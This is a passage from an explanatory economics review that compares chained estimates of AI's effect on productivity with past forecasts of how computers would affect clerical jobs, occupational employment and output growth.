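| Product over ten years | 0.66% | 6.84% | 10.3 | 2.33 | 100% |

Exposure explains almost half of the gap, and adding the share worth automating brings the total to 80%. The two papers therefore differ much more on how much work AI will affect than on how much it helps.

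Aghion and Bunel's 60% exposure figure is also their weakest input. It comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues that scores occupations by the abilities they require. As with other such indices, researchers have to choose a cut-off to turn the scores into a share of work. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the 60% isn't a share of GDP, but assume that the share of GDP would be similar. Another study they cite, which scores tasks directly, puts exposure at 18.5% in advanced economies, close to Acemoglu's figure.

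But Acemoglu's 20% may be too low. Arnon gets 40% from the same ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which sort tasks into five categories by how much of the task AI could do. The two differ on the category for tasks of which AI could do between 50% and 90%. Eloundou and colleagues scored it 0.5 to allow comparison with other measures. Acemoglu read that score as "50% of the task" and counted the whole category as unexposed because he required a majority. Arnon counts these tasks at 70%, the middle of their range, which is closer to the original definition. Arnon's reading would raise Acemoglu's TFP gain to 1.3% over ten years and lower Aghion and Bunel's estimate from 0.68 to 0.46 points a year.

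Aghion and Bunel object that Acemoglu holds the share of exposed tasks worth automating at 23% for ten years, as if AI would never get cheaper. They combine a study that found computing costs falling by 22% a year with Svanberg and colleagues' simulations, and conclude that about half of exposed tasks would be worth automating within a decade. Some increase is surely right, but computing is only part of the cost of an AI system. If the cost of adapting the system to each firm falls more slowly, 50% is too high.

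The saving is higher because Aghion and Bunel include an experiment in which programmers with AI finished a task 56% faster. Acemoglu left it out because the task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel also use the 25% gain that customer-support agents reached after a few months with the assistant, instead of the 14% average.

The labour shares differ only because Aghion and Bunel took their 57% from an earlier version of Acemoglu's paper in June 2024, four months before the revised article came out. With 57%, Acemoglu's calculation gives 0.71%, the headline figure in the April draft. This confirms that the drop to 0.66% in the published article came from a revised labour share.

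Aghion and Bunel's abstract calls 0.68 points a year a "median estimate", but they calculated it by multiplying one chosen value for each link. They got the range of 0.07 to 1.24 by multiplying all the lowest values together, then all the highest. If the links are independent, this makes the range much wider than a normal margin of error. If every value within each link's range were equally likely, the average result would be 0.43, and only about one result in eight would exceed 0.68.

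### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

In November 2025, Anthropic reported time savings estimated from a sample of 100,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, rather than from published experiments. Claude estimated how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken the user with AI. By these estimates, the typical task would have taken about an hour and a half, and AI cut that time by about 80%.

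Anthropic then matched the conversations to O\*NET tasks and took the logarithm of each speed-up. It weighted each result by the task's share of working time in its occupation (also estimated by Claude) and by the occupation's share of US pay. Tasks that didn't appear in the sample counted as zero. Spread over ten years, the total came to 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, or 1.1 points of TFP growth. Software developers contributed 19% of the total.

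Anthropic presents this estimate as an illustration of what current usage implies rather than a forecast. It assumes that every worker who does one of these tasks will use AI for it within ten years, but also that the models don't improve. The measured speed-ups are probably too large, because Claude has no record of the time people spend checking or rewriting its work after the conversation ends, and because people tend to bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well.

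In Anthropic's main test of Claude's time estimates, which used 1,000 software tasks, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the time developers actually took, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is a respectable result for ranking tasks by length, but the chain of estimates depends on the ratio between times with and without AI, which Anthropic had no real-world data to check.

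In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million conversations and a million automated requests from business customers. It also tested several adjustments.

| Version | Labour productivity growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.8 |
| Speed-ups reduced for tasks where Claude often fails | 1.0–1.2 |
| Bottlenecks between tasks (σ = 0.5) | 0.7–0.9 |
| Both failures and bottlenecks | 0.6–0.8 |
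| Workers shift towards tasks that AI speeds up (σ = 1.5) | 2.2–2.6 |
| No minimum number of conversations per task | About 5 |

The adjustment for bottlenecks halves the estimate, whereas the OECD's adjustment for spending shifts made little difference, because the speed-ups differ. The OECD paper assumes savings of about 30%, for which σ matters little, while Anthropic's data imply that many tasks become five or ten times as fast, which makes σ matter more.

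The last row of the table has the largest effect, though it has received less attention than the others. Anthropic counts a task only if it appears at least 200 times in the million conversations. Without that minimum, the many rare tasks raise the estimate to about 5 points. Anthropic chose 200 because it reproduces the 1.8-point estimate from the smaller sample, so the match between the two reports doesn't confirm the figure.

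Adhikari argues that larger speed-ups explain nearly all of the roughly 16-fold gap between Anthropic's and Acemoglu's estimates. In Adhikari's comparison, both estimates cover about 18% to 20% of US pay, but the speed-up is 9 to 12 times in Anthropic's data and at most 1.6 times in Acemoglu's. However, multiplying 18% to 20% of pay by the logarithm of a 9- to 12-fold speed-up gives 4 to 5 points a year, not Anthropic's 1.8. Adhikari's coverage figure may include the rarely seen tasks that Anthropic left out.

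Working back from the published totals shows instead that adoption explains a little over half of the gap between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates on a logarithmic scale. Acemoglu multiplies by 23% for the share of work worth automating, while Anthropic assumes full adoption, which makes its estimate 4.3 times as large. Exposure multiplied by savings adds a factor of 3.3, since it comes to 18% over the decade for Anthropic and 5.4% (20% × 27%) for Acemoglu. The remaining factor of about 1.1 is labour's share of costs. Adhikari defends Anthropic's adoption assumption on the grounds that people who use Claude for a task have already decided that it's worthwhile. But that is true only of current users, who may be a minority of the people who do the task.

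### Estimates that share sources

Several of these estimates are close together, but they often rely on the same few studies. For example, Cunningham summarizes a 2025 estimate for Europe by Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that uses Acemoglu's exposure, adoption and savings figures.

| Source | Estimates that use it |
|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings | Acemoglu, Arnon, OECD, IMF |
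| Svanberg and colleagues' figures for computer vision | Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel, Arnon, IMF |
| Experiments on customer support and writing | Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel, Arnon, IMF |

If the correct figure for work worth automating were 40% instead of 23%, the estimates by Acemoglu, Arnon and the IMF would each have to rise by 74%. Agreement among them is therefore not evidence that the 23% is right. The spread of published estimates can also understate the uncertainty, because it doesn't reflect errors they all share.

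Estimates that use the same inputs can still differ. The IMF estimates a gain of about 1% over five years, or 0.2 points a year, which is three times Acemoglu's annual rate. Part of the difference is that the IMF spreads the gains over five years instead of ten.

Some figures that look like separate estimates are assumptions borrowed from earlier ones. In a model the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published in 2024, GDP is almost 30% higher after ten years, on the assumption that AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Cunningham traces that assumption to Goldman Sachs and a paper by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. The Baily paper cites Goldman Sachs's forecast but also has its own calculation, in which total output rises by 18% if AI makes knowledge workers, who produce 60% of output, 30% more productive. An analyst who treated Goldman Sachs and the BIS as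 independent sources for the 1.5 points would be counting one forecast twice.

Historical comparisons don't rely on the shared task data. In Europe, labour productivity growth rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% between 1921 and 1932, as factories adopted electricity. In the US, it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% when computers and the internet spread in the late 1990s. Aghion and Bunel use these differences to suggest that AI could add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. But this assumes that the new technology caused all of the acceleration, and that AI will resemble two of the most successful technologies in history. The result is also for labour productivity, so it isn't directly comparable with their 0.68 points for TFP.

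### Growth accounting as an alternative

The economists Carol Corrado, Jonathan Haskel, Filippo Bontadini and Cecilia Jona-Lasinio call the usual method "task accounting". They describe their own approach as a complement to it, but they identify two things that task accounting misses.

Their criticism starts with exposure. The broad version of Eloundou and colleagues' measure includes tasks that AI could speed up if someone built extra software. National accounts treat software as capital, so firms have to invest before they get these gains. A chain that goes straight from exposure to TFP leaves out that investment. It also leaves out how AI can make other intangible assets, such as data, designs, marketing and research, cheaper to produce.

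Growth accounting follows the money spent on the new technology instead. In simplified form, a technology's contribution to labour productivity growth is:

(its producers' share of GDP × their TFP growth) + (its share of income × growth in its use per hour worked)

Steam took so long to matter because it was a small share of the economy. Between 1760 and 1800, steam-engine production was about 0.2% of British GDP and its TFP grew by about 3% a year, which added 0.006 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The use of steam engines grew by 4% a year, but they earned only 0.1% of income, so this added another 0.004 points, for a total of 0.01. Software production is already about 4% of GDP in some economies, so the same 3% TFP growth in production alone would add 0.12 points a year.

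Bontadini and colleagues calculate that AI could add up to 1 percentage point a year to US labour productivity growth in the long run, and about 0.3 points in Europe. The US figure is about eight times Acemoglu's figure of 0.12 for labour productivity. It depends on an assumption about how much faster productivity will grow in creating software and other intangibles than in the rest of the economy. They describe a wide range of possible outcomes, so growth accounting replaces uncertainty about exposure and adoption with uncertainty about this difference in productivity growth.

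They also argue that AI's effect is already visible in the statistics. US labour productivity growth outside farming rose from 0.8% a year in 2012–2017 to 2.0% in 2017–2024, and they attribute half of the increase to software and software research. But that half includes all software, whether or not it uses AI, and most of the later period came before ChatGPT. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far. They think the recent acceleration probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The software figures are therefore better read as an upper limit on AI's contribution to date.

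Bontadini and colleagues call AI an "innovation in the method of innovation", but they don't try to estimate how it might transform science. Their estimate of 1 percentage point a year therefore leaves out this effect, as Acemoglu's does.

### The channels Acemoglu leaves out

The most common objection to Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate is that it is reasonable for the savings from automating and assisting current tasks but poor for AI's total effect, because it leaves out the channels that may matter most: better machines for work that is already automated, new tasks, and faster research. Electricity and computers had much of their effect through such channels. Aghion and Bunel raise the same criticism of their own figure, saying some readers may see it as a lower bound because it excludes the production of ideas. They add that it could also be too high, because a few large companies control much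 of the data and computing power and could keep out new competitors.

Economists who include more channels get a much wider range of estimates. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030 that include innovation and unemployment as well as automation. The MIT Stone Center breaks the TFP gains down into links like those in Acemoglu's estimate.

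| | Modest scenario | Extreme scenario | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Share of cases in which people use AI | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| Cost saving (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.7 |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| Product over six years | 0.72% | 14.4% | 20 |

No link in the chain differs by more than a factor of three, but the results of multiplying the links differ by a factor of 20. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual GDP growth.

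Growth of 15% would require removing bottlenecks very quickly. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively but think economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. If normal growth is about 2%, AI would add 2 to 3 percentage points a year, more than any estimate in the main table.

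Acemoglu accepts that new tasks matter. He told Fortune (2026) that large productivity gains from automation are possible but harder to achieve than people presume. He called new tasks, which let workers do things they couldn't do before, the "real pathway" for AI to complement people. He disagrees with his critics partly about whether AI companies are building tools that create such tasks. In a July 2026 essay, published in Chinese by Huxiu as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he argues that these companies focus too much on imitating and replacing workers.

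He also thinks that adoption will be slow. The essay gives the example of speech recognition. A commercial product reached 95% accuracy in 1997, yet consumers got little benefit for the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor marketing choices and compatibility problems. The essay predicts that AI will be able to completely replace less than 5% of work within ten years. That is close to the 4.6% of work in his 2024 calculation, although the earlier figure also included tasks in which AI only assists. *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, April 2026) reported that he rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that automation would be widespread within a few years.

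In October 2026, Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects them with answers by the economist Joshua Gans. Acemoglu wrote that current models have impressive capabilities and that AI is potentially "very important and transformative". But he suspects that the way companies train them produces "distorted intelligence", which becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it. Gans replies that a system can be both highly capable and distorted, and that people can learn to manage its faults through use. The dispute matters for growth estimates because, in Anthropic's calculation, allowing for failed tasks alone removed between a third and almost half of the estimated growth. A chained estimate that assumes constant reliability would therefore be too high if Acemoglu is right and too low if models become more dependable.

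## Past forecasts of computers' effect on jobs

Most of the AI forecasts in the previous section cover periods that haven't ended, so nobody can compare them with the outcome yet. But economists used similar chains in the 1980s to forecast what computers would do to office jobs, and in 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how many jobs computers could take over. We can compare those forecasts with employment statistics.

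### Two links for every occupation

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment in each occupation about ten years ahead by multiplying two links within each industry and adding up the results:

jobs in an occupation = (E₁ × s₁) + (E₂ × s₂) + …

E is an industry's total employment, and s is the share of its workers in a given occupation. New technology affects the forecast mainly through s. For example, an analyst who expected word processors to reduce banks' need for typists would lower the projected share of bank workers who are typists.

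The projections for 1984 to 1995 covered 378 industries and more than 500 occupations. The Bureau later checked the 348 occupations whose definitions had stayed comparable and found an average absolute error of about 24%. Errors averaged about 12% for occupations with more than 500,000 workers and 29% for those with fewer than 100,000. The projections were more accurate for nine broad groups of occupations, where the largest error was 11.3%.

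The Bureau also predicted the direction of change correctly for more than 70% of occupations. A forecaster who predicted growth for every occupation would have been right 66% of the time, because 231 of the 348 grew. The Bureau failed to predict growth for only 16 of those 231, but it projected a decline for only 37 of the 117 that shrank. Many of the others that shrank were in manufacturing, where employment fell although the Bureau had expected it to rise.

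Part of the problem was caution. The Bureau's guidelines told analysts to treat a change of 10% to 20% in an occupation's share of an industry as "significant", and 20% or more as "very significant". The Bureau later decided these thresholds were too low and raised them to 35% and 50%.

### Office computers and clerical jobs

The Bureau expected computers to slow the growth of clerical and administrative work, the largest group of occupations. It projected 10.5% growth, but actual growth was 20.5%.

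Most of this error had little to do with computers. The Bureau also underestimated growth in total employment, which rose by 21.8% instead of the projected 15%. If it had known the 1995 total and kept its forecast of the clerical share, it would have projected clerical growth of 17%. About two-thirds of the error therefore came from underestimating total employment, and a third from misjudging the clerical share.

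The Bureau's forecast of 10.5% growth in the number of secretaries was close to the actual 11.6%. It also projected 3.5% growth for typists, but their number fell by 28%. Its analysts knew that word processors reduced the need for typists, but they assumed that most workplaces already had the equipment and that the decline would not speed up.

Computer jobs were also hard to forecast. The Bureau projected that employment of programmers would grow by 78% as computers became cheaper and more versatile. It grew by only 27%, because the same improvements let computer users and other specialists take over some of the programmers' tasks. The Bureau projected 64% growth for systems analysts and computer scientists, and their number grew by 181%. Its projection for the two occupations combined was only 9% too low, so it forecast the amount of computer work fairly well but misjudged who would do it.

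### Tracing an error to its link

Once the 1995 figures were available, the Bureau could work out which link had caused each error. It recalculated employment using the true industry totals and its own projected shares, so any remaining error came from the shares. Then it did the reverse, using the true shares and its projected industry totals.

| Occupation | Error from shares alone | Error from industry totals alone | Error in the projection |
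|---|---|---|---|
| Roustabouts | 38% too high | 115% too high | 190% too high |
| Typists | 56% too high | 8% too low | 44% too high |
| Bank tellers | 12% too low | 9% too high | 4% too low |
| Secretaries | 4.5% too high | 6% too low | 1% too low |

(The Bureau published the size of each link's error but not its direction. The directions in the table are the ones that fit the final error.)

Roustabouts are oilfield labourers. The Bureau projected that there would be 79,000 of them in 1995, but there were only 27,000. The wrong industry totals alone would have made the projection 2.15 times the true number, and the wrong shares alone would have made it 1.38 times. Multiplying the two gives 2.97, or 197% too high, which is close to the actual error of 190%. The small difference is probably because roustabouts work in more than one industry and the Bureau multiplied totals by shares separately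 for each. The usual shortcut of adding percentage errors would give only 153%, so it doesn't work for errors this large.

The near-perfect forecast for secretaries was partly luck. The Bureau underestimated the size of the industries that employ secretaries and overestimated secretaries' share of the workforce in those industries, and the two errors nearly canceled out. Someone judging the method by this result alone would have thought both estimates were accurate.

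Bank tellers show the opposite pattern, since they made up a larger share of their industries' workers than the Bureau had expected.

Across all occupations, weighted by employment, the projected shares alone produced an average error of 7.7%, and the projected industry totals produced one of 5.6%. The occupational mix, where analysts had to judge the effects of technology, was therefore the larger source of error. Much of the 5.6% probably reflects the projection of total employment, which was also 5.6% too low.

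### Later projections

In *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections*, Wyatt (2010) found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for that decade generally did better than naive models, most of which assumed that the previous decade's trends would continue. Wyatt could compare only about half of the occupations because job classifications had changed.

The labour force projection in the same evaluation is also the product of two estimates, the working-age population and the share of it that works or looks for work. The population estimate was 3.3% too low, mainly because the Census Bureau had underestimated immigration, while the participation rate was 1.4 percentage points too high. The errors partly cancelled, and the projected labour force was 1.7% too low.

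The results for men and women show how misleading this kind of cancellation can be. For men, the projected participation rate was almost exactly right, so it did not offset the error in population, and the projected labour force was 3.1 million too small. For women, the projected population and participation rate were both wrong by a few per cent, but the errors largely offset each other, and the projected labour force was within 0.4 million of the actual 70.2 million.

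The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that the Bureau's projections for 2006 to 2016 had the correct direction for 78% of occupations. The Bureau was right only 57% of the time about which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole, not much better than a coin toss. It projected average growth of 10.4%, but the 2007–2009 recession and slow recovery reduced actual growth to 3.6%. The total error across detailed occupations was 14.5%, compared with 15.8% for a naive model based on occupational shares, so detailed knowledge of industries and technologies reduced the error by only 1.3 percentage points.

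### The word processor chain

Predictions that computers would displace large numbers of clerical workers go back to the first business computers and were frequent, according to BLS economist Riche (1982). Instead, clerical employment in the US rose from about 10 million in 1960 to more than 18 million in 1980, and from 15% to 19% of all jobs.

Cheap microprocessors revived these fears in the early 1980s. Wassily Leontief, who had won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 1982 essay that past experience was no longer a reliable guide because machines were taking over mental as well as physical work. In 1984, Leontief and Duchin published a detailed model of automation and employment in the US up to 2000. They concluded that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment by then if the economy adapted well, but they expected clerical work to stop growing.

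Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, went through the assumptions behind that forecast. For typists, they form a chain much like the ones that economists now use for AI. Word processors would affect 100% of a typist's time, 70% of typists would have one by 1990, and those who did would save 80% of their time:

100% × 70% × 80% = 56%

The same amount of typing would therefore need 56% fewer typists. For secretaries, Leontief and Duchin assumed that 24% typed full time and the rest spent 20% of their time typing. Typing would then be 39% of secretaries' work, so a 56% saving on typing would reduce their total work by 22%. They also added savings from office systems that link several machines.

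Hunt and Hunt thought the 80% saving was far too high. Leontief and Duchin had cited reports of savings of 20% in a research organisation and up to 50% elsewhere, but they chose a figure in line with a trade magazine article that put the increase in output at 500% to 1,000%. With a saving of 20%, the chain for typists gives 14% instead of 56%.

The adoption step also had problems, because Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processors would spread at the same rate in every industry and size of firm. Banks and insurers already had many of them, so they couldn't get the same gains again. An office with one secretary would be unlikely to dismiss that person just because typing took less time.

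Another objection was that the chain left out growth in demand. Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processors would cause no lasting increase in the amount of typing people wanted. Hunt and Hunt called this untenable, because people ask for more revisions when a machine makes documents easy to revise. They also expected cheaper office work to lower the prices of services such as banking, so customers would buy more of them.

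The baseline distorted the results in a different way, because Leontief and Duchin isolated the effect of computers by allowing no other source of productivity growth. In their model, demand for food rose but farming methods hardly improved, so the number of farm workers grew by 46% between 1982 and 1995, after decades of decline. Total employment in the model grew by 34%. Hunt and Hunt warned that policymakers might mistake such figures for forecasts.

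### What happened to the clerical forecasts

The table shows Leontief and Duchin's projections alongside the Bureau's and the actual changes. Their projections cover a period that starts two years earlier, so the comparison is approximate.

| | Leontief and Duchin, 1982–95 | BLS, 1984–95 | Actual, 1984–95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | +34% | +15% | +22% |
| All clerical jobs | −1.4% | +10.5% | +20.5% |
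| Secretaries, typists and stenographers | −7.2% | +6.8% | +0.6% |
| Bank tellers | −18.2% | +5.1% | +9.7% |
| Cashiers | +39.4% | +30.3% | +52.8% |

Leontief and Duchin were badly wrong about clerical work as a whole and about bank tellers, but their forecast for secretaries looks better. The group they call "secretaries" probably includes typists and stenographers, because it had 5 million members in 1982, far more than the 3 million secretaries the Bureau counted in 1984. If so, the actual change of 0.6% was about midway between their forecast and the Bureau's. The group's share of all jobs fell by 17%, compared with the 7% fall implied by the Bureau's figures and the 31% fall implied by Leontief and Duchin's.

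The chained estimate for typing was therefore too pessimistic, but it identified work that computers were about to reduce. The larger mistake was to expect similar reductions across the rest of clerical work. For example, the number of bill collectors more than doubled, and the number of teachers' aides rose by 63%.

Hunt and Hunt made their own forecast without chaining estimates. They expected clerical jobs to grow at the average rate for all jobs or slightly below it. Clerical jobs actually grew by 20.5%, compared with 21.8% for all jobs. They based their forecast largely on how earlier predictions had failed and how fast the industries that employed clerical workers were growing.

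Hunt and Hunt were equally sceptical of a study by David Roessner and colleagues at Georgia Tech, which covered banking and insurance up to 2000. For banks, the study multiplied an 82% increase in clerical workload by a 59% reduction in the time needed per unit of work, which meant 25% fewer clerical workers than in 1980. The time savings depended on voice recognition being widely used by 1992 and on "self-generating" software by 1998. Hunt and Hunt considered forecasts beyond ten years too uncertain to guide policy. AI systems now write software, but they began doing so on a large scale more than two decades after 1998. A forecaster can be right about what a technology will eventually do and still get the employment figures wrong because of the timing.

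Leontief's broader worry about unemployment also proved premature. The US rate was above 10% when his 1982 essay appeared, but it has been at 5.5% or lower during several periods since, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. Conversable Economist gives Leontief more credit for expecting machines to make incomes less equal, which did happen.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Science for the People's *Unionized or Computerized* cites earlier, little-known expert estimates that factory and office automation could affect 45 million US jobs, or 45% of the total. Those figures imply a total of 100 million jobs, which suggests the estimates date from around 1980.

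Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, reconstruct how Frey and Osborne arrived at their figure:

1. At a workshop in Oxford, Frey, Osborne and a group of machine learning experts looked at the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations. They labelled an occupation 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They gave 37 of the 70 a 1.
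2. Frey and Osborne chose nine O\*NET characteristics that they thought made work hard to automate, such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity. They fitted a statistical model that predicts an occupation's label from these characteristics.
3. They used the model to calculate a probability of automation for 702 occupations.
4. They classed every occupation with a probability of at least 0.7 as high risk and added up the people working in them in 2010.

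The 70 labels are the only information about computers' abilities in the calculation, and some are hard to defend. The experts labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the listed tasks for these jobs include interviewing staff and advising managers. They were also told to assume that enough data would be available, which removed part of the problem, since collecting information is an important task in many of the jobs they labelled.

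Frey and Osborne argued that dexterity protects jobs from automation, but their model tends to give higher automation scores to occupations that require more dexterity. Coelli and Borland think the original labels are the most likely cause.

The cut-off matters as much here as it does for the AI exposure indices. In Coelli and Borland's version, which leaves out self-employed people, a cut-off of 0.7 puts 48% of workers at high risk, compared with 64% at 0.5 and 31% at 0.9. Replacing Frey and Osborne's model with either of two simpler ones changed the result less, to 54% and 55% at the 0.7 cut-off.

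The method also treats everyone in an occupation as equally replaceable. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used survey data on what individual workers do and put the share of US jobs at risk at 9%. But their data sorted workers into only 39 broad occupations, and Coelli and Borland think this, rather than differences between people doing the same job, explains most of the gap between the two estimates.

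### One set of scores in many countries

Researchers soon applied the American scores to other countries. Coelli and Borland list studies of Australia, Finland, Norway, Singapore, the UK, Germany, Japan and South Africa, and a World Bank report covering 40 developing countries. These studies usually match the scores to a country's own occupations and count the workers in those above the cut-off. The study of Finland and Norway put about a third of jobs at risk.

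These results all depend on the same 70 labels, so they don't independently confirm that automation threatens a large share of jobs around the world. If the labels are too pessimistic, every country's figure is too high. Differences between countries mostly reflect how many people work in each occupation. They are weak evidence of whether a shop assistant in South Africa does the same tasks as one in the US, or whether South African employers would find it worthwhile to automate those tasks.

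### Testing the scores against employment

Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." Their 47% figure is an estimate of exposure, based on what computers could do, and does not account for the rate of adoption. But they also suggested that computers were likely to replace workers in high-probability occupations "relatively soon", so it is reasonable to ask whether those occupations did worse than others.

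Coelli and Borland compared the scores with changes in US employment between 2013 and 2018 in 701 occupations. Employment grew by about 7.4% in high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result was clearer across the full range of probability scores. Employment in occupations with a score of 1 grew by 6.6 percentage points less than in those with a score of 0, although the scores explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth.

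Economists' older, simpler classification did better. It sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are mainly mental or manual. Routine mental jobs, such as clerical and sales work, grew by only about 1%, while the other three groups grew by 11% to 12%. These categories alone explained 8% of the variation. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for them, the effect of Frey and Osborne's scores fell to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. The scores reflected much of the same pattern, rating 81% of routine mental work as high risk, compared with 12% of non-routine mental work.

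A longer comparison, from 2010 to 2018, gave similar results. With the older categories included, occupations with higher scores grew slightly faster, though not significantly. Personal care aides, an occupation that Frey and Osborne put at high risk, grew from 1.14 million workers in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018. The later study of US unemployment by Frank, Ahn and Moro, described in the section on exposure indices, also found that individual indices were poor predictors of who lost work between 2010 and 2020.

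Five to eight years is a short period for testing a forecast about the next one or two decades, and adoption may have been slow. Employment can also grow in an occupation that is losing tasks to computers if demand for its services rises fast enough. The comparison is better evidence about the ranking of occupations than about the 47% figure, which employment statistics could not confirm or contradict because it came with no adoption rate or firm date.

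## Past forecasts of productivity gains from computers and the internet

Productivity forecasts are harder to check than job forecasts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could trace its errors about typists and roustabouts because it later counted the workers. Nobody can count the output that a computer adds, so economists have to estimate it even in hindsight.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The US National Academies later recounted that American firms bought ever cheaper and more powerful computers through the 1970s and 1980s, but the benefits they expected did not show up in measured productivity. This mismatch became known as Solow's paradox. The Federal Reserve economists Oliner and Sichel (1994) concluded in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* that the mismatch was not a puzzle and that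 expectations had been unrealistic.

### Computers' share of income

Oliner and Sichel used growth accounting, the method that Bontadini and colleagues later applied to AI. For the use of computers, the calculation has two links:

contribution to output growth = computers' share of income × growth in computing capital

Computing capital is the stock of computers adjusted for quality, so a new PC twice as powerful as an old one counts as two old ones. The share of income is the fraction of the economy's total income that businesses earn from their computers.

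Economists can't observe computers' share of national income directly, so they infer it by assuming that firms invest sensibly and that every type of capital therefore earns the same return after costs. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) puts this return at about 4% for 1997. PCs depreciated by about 30% that year and lost another 34% of their value because newer machines were cheaper. A firm with $1,000 worth of PCs therefore had to earn about $680 from them in a year to do as well as it would have with a building or a lorry. If the country's PCs were worth 2% of annual national income, their share of income would be 68% of that, or about 1.4%.

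Growth accounting assumes that computers earn a normal return, so it can't test whether they were a good investment. If firms had wasted half of their computer spending, the method would still credit the machines with a normal return, and the waste would appear as lower total factor productivity.

### What changed between 1994 and 2000

By 2000, Oliner and Sichel were using nearly the same method to argue that information technology was the main reason for faster growth. The table gives their later estimates for computer hardware. The contributions differ slightly from the product of the two links because Oliner and Sichel calculated the contributions year by year.

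| Period | Share of income | Growth in computing capital, per year | Contribution to output growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–90 | 1.0% | 31.4% | 0.28 |
| 1991–95 | 1.4% | 17.5% | 0.24 |
| 1996–99 | 1.8% | 36.0% | 0.62 |

In the late 1990s, computing capital's share of income rose by less than a third and its growth rate doubled. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate accounts for about three-quarters of the increase in their product.

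Falling prices drove much of that growth. According to the National Academies, computer and semiconductor prices fell by 15% a year before 1995 and by 28% a year afterwards. A firm with a constant budget gets 18% more computing power each year if prices fall by 15%, and 39% more if they fall by 28%. Firms also increased their spending. The 1994 conclusion was right for its period, but anyone who projected its small contribution forward would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 within a few years.

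With software and communications equipment included, the contribution of information technology rose from 0.54 to 1.08 points a year, and hardware accounted for about 70% of that increase. Computer production also became more efficient. Oliner and Sichel inferred this from prices, reasoning that if chips get much cheaper while chipmakers' own costs stay the same, chipmakers must be producing more with the same inputs. Labour productivity growth rose by about 1 percentage point between the first and second halves of the decade. They attributed about two-thirds of that rise to information technology, with 0.46 points from its use and 0.26 from the production of computers and the chips inside them.

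Other economists got very different results from similar data. Oliner and Sichel compared their own figure for hardware in 1996–98, 0.58 points a year, with three others:

- Karl Whelan estimated 0.82, because he assumed that old computers stay fully productive until firms scrap them.
- Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh estimated 0.36. They counted housing and consumer durables as part of the economy, which made business computers a smaller share of it, and they assumed that new machines take time to become productive.
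- Michael Kiley estimated −0.27 for the longer period from 1985 to 1998, because he subtracted the cost of the disruption that new computers cause.

Even estimates of past growth disagreed about whether computers had raised it at all. Most of the gap between Oliner and Sichel's estimate and Jorgenson and Stiroh's comes from the income share (1.65% against 1.12%), which depends on how each pair defined the economy and the computer stock.

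### An early estimate for the internet

Oliner and Sichel also made a quick chained estimate of how much e-commerce had raised efficiency by 1999. They started with a high estimate of US e-commerce, $135 billion, most of it between businesses. They assumed a saving of 10%, a round figure based on a study that found books and CDs were 9% to 16% cheaper online than in shops. Goods that sold for $135 billion online would have cost $150 billion through ordinary channels, a saving of $15 billion. That is 0.2% of output in a $7 trillion business economy, or about 0.05 percentage points a year over four years.

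Both links were weak. The saving came from two retail products, but Oliner and Sichel applied it to trade between businesses as well. They also pointed out that few online shops were making a profit, so some of the discount was meant to win customers and was not a real saving. Estimates of trade volume also varied widely. The *E-Commerce and Development Report 2001* from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, lists five estimates of global business-to-business e-commerce in 2000, from $200 billion to $604 billion. But the result was so small that it would still have been minor if tripled, so the conclusion that e-commerce had hardly affected productivity by 1999 was probably safe.

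Forecasters expected much more from the following decade.

### Goldman Sachs and purchasing costs

*The Economic Effects of Business to Business Internet Activity* (Brookes and Wahhaj, 2001) forecast that companies buying from one another online would raise output in the major industrialised economies by about 5% in the long run. Brookes and Wahhaj, at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, started from estimates of how much companies would save. They put these savings through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and then through the International Monetary Fund's model of the world economy.

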